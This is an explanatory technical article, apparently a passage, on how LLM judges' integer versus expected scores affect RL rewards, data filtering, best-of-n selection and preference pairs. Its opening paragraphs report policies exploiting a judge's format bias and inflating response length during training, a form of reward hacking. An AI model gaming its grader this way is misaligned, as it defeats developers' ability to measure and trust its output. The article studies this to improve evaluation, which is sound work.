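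They also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Exploitation began earlier with a larger bonus, but once it began, the format feature spread at about the same speed for every bonus size. This suggests that weak biases can still do damage, given enough training. But the clean scores appear to run from 0 to 1, so even the smallest bonus was about 24 times as large, relative to the range, as the 0.05 points in the example above. A five-point integer scale would also register a bonus of that size, so the experiment doesn't show whether expected scores make exploitation worse.

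Integer rewards don't prevent responses from growing longer during training. In Liu and colleagues' single-judge runs, the average response grew from 1,610 characters before training to 4,742 after training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, and 97% of responses reached the length limit. On the 1,000-conversation subset, the trained model scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average from 3,869 characters to 1,815, and the score rose from 0.296 to 0.314.

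The earlier comparison of 0–10 ratings with true/false verdicts suggests that finer rewards can also help, but StepFun chose a coarser scale, partly to prevent exploitation.

In one case, the database task from Kwok and colleagues, training on expected scores instead of integers would roughly triple both the signal and the noise. On a five-point scale, integer scores usually tied the two attempts, while expected scores always separated them but sometimes in the wrong order. If the two attempts formed a GRPO group, each grading would push toward the correct attempt (+1), away from it (−1) or not at all (0). The average push (the signal) would be 0.12 with integers and 0.38 with expected scores, while its standard deviation (the noise) would rise from 0.32 to 0.92. The ratio of signal to noise would barely change, from 0.37 to 0.41.

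The developer needs a different judge to detect a bias that the policy has learned. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to evaluate their models as well as to train some of them, then regraded the same responses with GLM-5.3-Flash.

| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.9 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.8 | 33.2 |
| Both, probability-weighted with filter | 36.4 | 35.5 |

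The two single-judge models scored equally with the first evaluator but 2.4 points apart with the second. The model trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores may have learned some of that judge's preferences, which would have raised its score when the same judge evaluated it. The probability-weighted model lost only 0.9 points, so its finer reward didn't cause an obvious problem of this kind. But it also had two judges and a filter, either of which could have prevented one.

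## How does the scale affect selection when the score is a filter?

A filter uses each score to decide whether to keep or discard an item. A coarse scale does the most harm when the cutoff falls within a large group of tied items. Expected scores help in that case, but they can't correct a judge that scores too leniently or gives high scores for the wrong qualities.

A fixed cutoff depends on the level of the scores, while choosing the best of several responses depends only on the order at the top. Misordering the poor responses doesn't change which one is chosen. Preference pairs, which train a model on a preferred and a rejected response, need a gap between the two scores that is large enough to trust the preference.

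### Keeping 3,000 of 10,000 items

Suppose a developer wants the best 3,000 of 10,000 items graded by the judge from the earlier tie calculation. That judge gives scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 2%, 8%, 20%, 55% and 15% of items, so a cutoff of 5 keeps 1,500 items and a cutoff of 4 keeps 7,000. The developer has to keep all the 5s and pick the other 1,500 at random from the 5,500 items that scored 4.

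A random draw takes 27% of the items scored 4, so it includes only about 410 of the best 1,500 among them. Even if every item scored 5 belongs in the selection, only 64% of the 3,000 selected items are correct choices.

Expected scores can rank the 5,500 tied items. Suppose they order 70% of the tied pairs correctly, about the rate that Wang and colleagues' results imply for pairs of responses to one prompt. If quality and expected score are both normally distributed among the tied items, the top 1,500 by expected score include about 820 of the best 1,500. This raises the share of correctly chosen items in the whole selection to 77%.

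Sorting all items by expected score can also exclude some items with an integer score of 5. An item with 45% probability on 5, 30% on 4 and 25% on 3 has an integer score of 5 but an expected score of 4.20. It ranks below an item with 55% on 4 and 45% on 5, which has an integer score of 4 but an expected score of 4.45.

### Three early filters

*AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to grade the accuracy of the 52,002 examples in Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses, from 0 to 5. ChatGPT gave scores in half-point steps. A cutoff of 4.5, chosen from the histogram of scores, kept 9,229 examples, and a cutoff of 4.0 kept about 39,000. Roughly 30,000 examples, or 57% of the data, therefore scored exactly 4.0, and no cutoff could keep more than 9,229 examples but fewer than about 39,000.

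The model trained on the 9,229 examples beat the one trained on all of Alpaca on four test sets, with GPT-4 as the judge. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples. The model trained on the 39,000 examples was about as good as the one trained on the full dataset. But the two cutoffs changed the amount of data as well as its quality, so a fairer comparison would have used 9,000 examples drawn from the 39,000. The model trained on the full dataset also scored higher on MMLU, a test of exam questions, by 40.9% to 38.8% for the smaller of two model sizes.

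Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, selected examples by rank instead of using a score cutoff. Their method, DEITA, sorts about 300,000 examples by complexity score times quality score and takes the top 6,000, skipping near-duplicates. ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores when it graded them one at a time, so they had it rank and score six versions of the same example in one prompt, then trained small models to predict the scores.

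The group's code for the complexity scorer, posted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face under the account hkust-nlp, calculates an expected score from the model's probabilities for the digits 1 to 6. If both scores were whole numbers from 1 to 6 instead, their product could take only 18 values, and the 6,000th place in the sorted list would almost certainly fall inside a large tie.

The DEITA model scored 6.46 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.84 for random selection and 5.61 for AlpaGasus-style selection from a smaller pool of 50,000. When both methods used 50,000 examples from a lower-quality pool and selected on quality alone, the trained scorer reached 5.29. Direct grading by ChatGPT reached 4.44, which was worse than random selection at 4.93. The grading method, the scorer and the way of reading the score all differ in these comparisons, so they don't show how much the expected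 score contributed.

FineWeb-Edu is a dataset of educational web pages selected by score. According to *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. The developers tried several prompt formats and found that an additive scale worked best. They trained a small model on those grades and used it to score 15 trillion tokens of text. They then rounded its scores to whole numbers and kept everything with at least a 3, so the cutoff on the unrounded scores was about 2.5.

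*GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later dataset, reports that a cutoff of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion tokens and a cutoff of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion. With only rounded scores, a developer who wanted 3 trillion would have to pick the rest at random from the 4.1 trillion that round to 2. The unrounded scores could rank that text without another round of scoring.

The developers chose a cutoff by comparing the quality of the trained models. A cutoff of 3 gave the best balance between performance on tests of knowledge and reasoning and performance on other tests, such as HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. Filtering raised the MMLU score from 33% to 37% and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. This is better evidence than the AlpaGasus comparison because the amount of training was fixed at 350 billion tokens. The best cutoff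 still depends on which tests matter to the developer.

Several recent filters reuse this scale. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) keeps it to make Romanian and English scores comparable. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) changes the prompt only by adding the language. A clean test of how to read the score would select equal amounts of data using one judge's integer scores and its expected scores, then train a model on each selection. Such a test is hard to find among the 2025 and 2026 filters. The nearest result is the preference training in *TrustJudge*, which also changed the number of points on the scale.

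### A better place for the line

Chuang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging It, Washing It*, compared the two kinds of score, though without training a model. GPT-4o-mini graded what 1,416 European companies had reported about their emissions targets, on a scale of 1 to 5. CDP, which collects these reports, had put 147 of the companies on its "A-List" of climate leaders. The test was how well the scores separated those companies from the rest.

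The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest difference, at any cutoff, between the share of A-List companies that pass and the share of other companies that pass. If 70% of A-List companies and 26% of the others pass at the cutoff where the difference is largest, the statistic is 0.44. Using expected scores raised it from 0.39 to 0.44.

Part of the reason may be that whole numbers from 1 to 5 allow only four useful cutoffs, while expected scores allow many more. Another measure, based on how far one group's scores would have to move to match the other's, hardly changed (0.180 to 0.184), so averaging seems to have made it easier to find a good cutoff between the groups without moving them much further apart. With only 147 A-List companies, the sampling error on their pass rate is up to 4 percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

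### When to set the cutoff again

A cutoff applies only to the judge, anchors and kind of data it was chosen for. If a new judge gives a 3 to a fifth of the items that scored 4 in the 10,000-item example, a cutoff of 4 keeps 5,900 items instead of 7,000.

Judges differ in how finely they score and how high they score. When Chen, Li and colleagues tried Claude-2 in place of ChatGPT, it scored in whole points, so a cutoff of 4.5 would keep only the 5s. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), which filters German web pages, chose Llama-3.3-70B over two other judges partly because of its score distribution. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) had people apply the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of Llama 3.1 70B. That gap may be larger than usual because the study used texts whose classifier scores had changed most after rewording.

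New anchors can also move items across the cutoff. In the climate study, describing the points of the scale shifted scores from 3 towards 2 and 4 but did not improve the separation between the groups.

If only the judge or the anchors change, roughly the same items should pass. The developer can regrade one set of items and pick the new cutoff that keeps the same share, as far as ties allow. That method is wrong when the data change, because a better dataset should have a higher pass rate. With ChatGPT as the judge, a cutoff of 4.5 kept 18% of Alpaca, 20% of a human-written dataset and about a quarter of a dataset with responses from GPT-4. People need to grade some of the new items near the cutoff to check that it still corresponds to the same quality. The Romanian project tested its judges on 50 native texts and 50 translated ones that kept their FineWeb-Edu scores, which helps to align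 scores across the two languages.

Data can also change because writers learn what scores well. Rewording pages in the style of Wikipedia raised the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores in all 26 subject areas tested. In the climate study, a language model was told to make companies sound greener. Their average score rose from 2.96 to 3.20 when the model was also told to preserve length and accuracy, and to 3.59 without those limits.

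### Picking the best of several responses

Adding responses makes ties at the top more common. If five responses get independent scores from the example distribution, two or more share the top score 59% of the time. With sixteen responses, this rises to 79%, because more of them score 5.

A finer scale can break those ties, but picking the maximum also picks favourable errors. The response with the highest score is usually better than average, and the judge has usually also been generous to it. If quality and re-scoring noise are normally distributed, the expected gain in quality over an average response is:

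gain = average maximum of n standard normal draws × standard deviation of quality × √reliability

The table uses a reliability of 0.55, the figure for a single grading in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. All values are in standard deviations of quality.

| Responses | Winner's lead in score | Lead in quality | Favourable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.38 | 1.31 | 1.07 |
| 100 | 3.38 | 1.86 | 1.52 |

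Selection still works, since quality rises with every row, but the winner's score overstates its quality by more in each row. Averaging four gradings of each of sixteen responses would raise the lead in quality from 1.31 to 1.61. Grading the winner again gives a fairer estimate of its quality. Neither step removes a consistent bias, and choosing the highest score will tend to select responses that benefit from that bias.

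An experiment with generated images shows most clearly what probabilities add. In *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers*, Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to answer yes or no when asked whether an image matches its prompt. Their system could generate nine images and keep one within 1.1 seconds. They tested it on GenEval, a benchmark that checks the objects in an image and their number, colour and position.

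| Selection | GenEval accuracy |
|---|---|
| One image, no selection | 71.6% |
| Random choice among images marked "yes" | 74.7% |
| Highest probability of "yes" | 80.5% |

The verdicts added 3.1 percentage points and the probabilities another 5.8. The comparison is fair because the baseline breaks ties at random instead of counting them as errors. Two other judges gained 3.5 and 2.5 points from the probabilities. The training labels came from GenEval's own automatic checker, so some of the gain may reflect that checker's biases. The weakest of the three judges scored 73.1% with three images, 74.7% with seven and 73.9% with eleven, which suggests that extra images soon stop helping when the judge is poor.

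### How much of the Terminal-Bench gain comes from the scale?

Kwok and colleagues had GPT-5.5 make five attempts at each of the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash choose one for each task. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time and the chosen attempts 86.5%, a gain of 3.4 percentage points, or three tasks. Perfect choices would have succeeded 92.1% of the time.

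Their method combines expected scores on a 20-level scale, eight repeated gradings, three criteria and a tournament. They report no result for an integer judge choosing among the same attempts, so we can't tell how many of the three tasks the scale accounts for. The 27% tie rate for integer scores comes from the separate test on pairs described earlier.

Their other experiments help separate the parts. The next table shows success rates in percent for software repair (SWE-Bench Lite) and two mathematics competitions.

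| Selection | SWE-Bench Lite | AIME | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 71.5 | 52.0 |
| Judge grades each attempt alone | 29.7 | 83.3 | 63.5 |
| Earlier pairwise method | 31.0 | 86.0 | 73.3 |
| Full method | 33.0 | 90.0 | 73.3 |

An ordinary judge grading each attempt alone provides more than half of the total gain in every column. The full method beats the earlier pairwise method by 2.0 and 4.0 points in the first two columns and ties it in the third, but the two methods differ in more than their use of expected scores. The full method also used fewer judge calls, so the comparison may understate its advantage.

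The tournament mainly saves money by requiring fewer comparisons. With twenty attempts per Terminal-Bench task, a randomly chosen attempt succeeded 52.6% of the time. Choosing an attempt by comparing every pair raised the success rate to 67.4% and took 13,111 comparisons, while the cheapest tournament reached 65.8% with 2,570.

In a test on pairs of robot videos, repeated grading raised the accuracy of expected scores in identifying the video with more progress from 81.5% with one grading to 87.4% with eight. Integer scores from the same model were 70.8% accurate. If that figure is for a single grading and counts ties as errors, a tie rate of 21% would be enough to explain the whole gap between 70.8% and 81.5%.

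### Preference pairs and the size of the gap

Random pairs from the example distribution tie 37% of the time, differ by one point 42% of the time and by more than one point 21% of the time. A one-point gap is weak evidence on its own, because unrounded scores of 4.45 and 4.55 become a 4 and a 5, and so do 3.55 and 4.95. With expected scores, the developer can set a minimum gap and discard pairs that fall below it.

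The minimum gap should depend on the noise in the scores. If each score has a noise standard deviation of 0.5 points, the gap between two scores has a noise standard deviation of 0.71. The scores of two equally good responses will differ by at least one point in 16% of pairs, and by at least two points in 0.5%. Pairing the highest-scoring of many responses with the lowest exaggerates the gap, because noise tends to raise the highest score and lower the lowest.

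Unlike in GRPO, the range can matter here. Kwok and colleagues convert a gap into the probability that one response is better:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

The tournament first rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, so the gap between two responses' scores can't exceed 1, and the probability that the higher-scored response is better can't exceed 73%. A gap of 0.1 gives 52%. On the original 1–20 scale, the same gap would be 1.9 points and would give 87%. The rescaling does little harm in the tournament, which needs only a ranking. But a developer who kept only pairs with a probability above 90% would keep none on the 0–1 scale and many on the 1–20 scale. To make the probabilities meaningful, the developer has to multiply the gap by a constant fitted to pairs whose better response is known.
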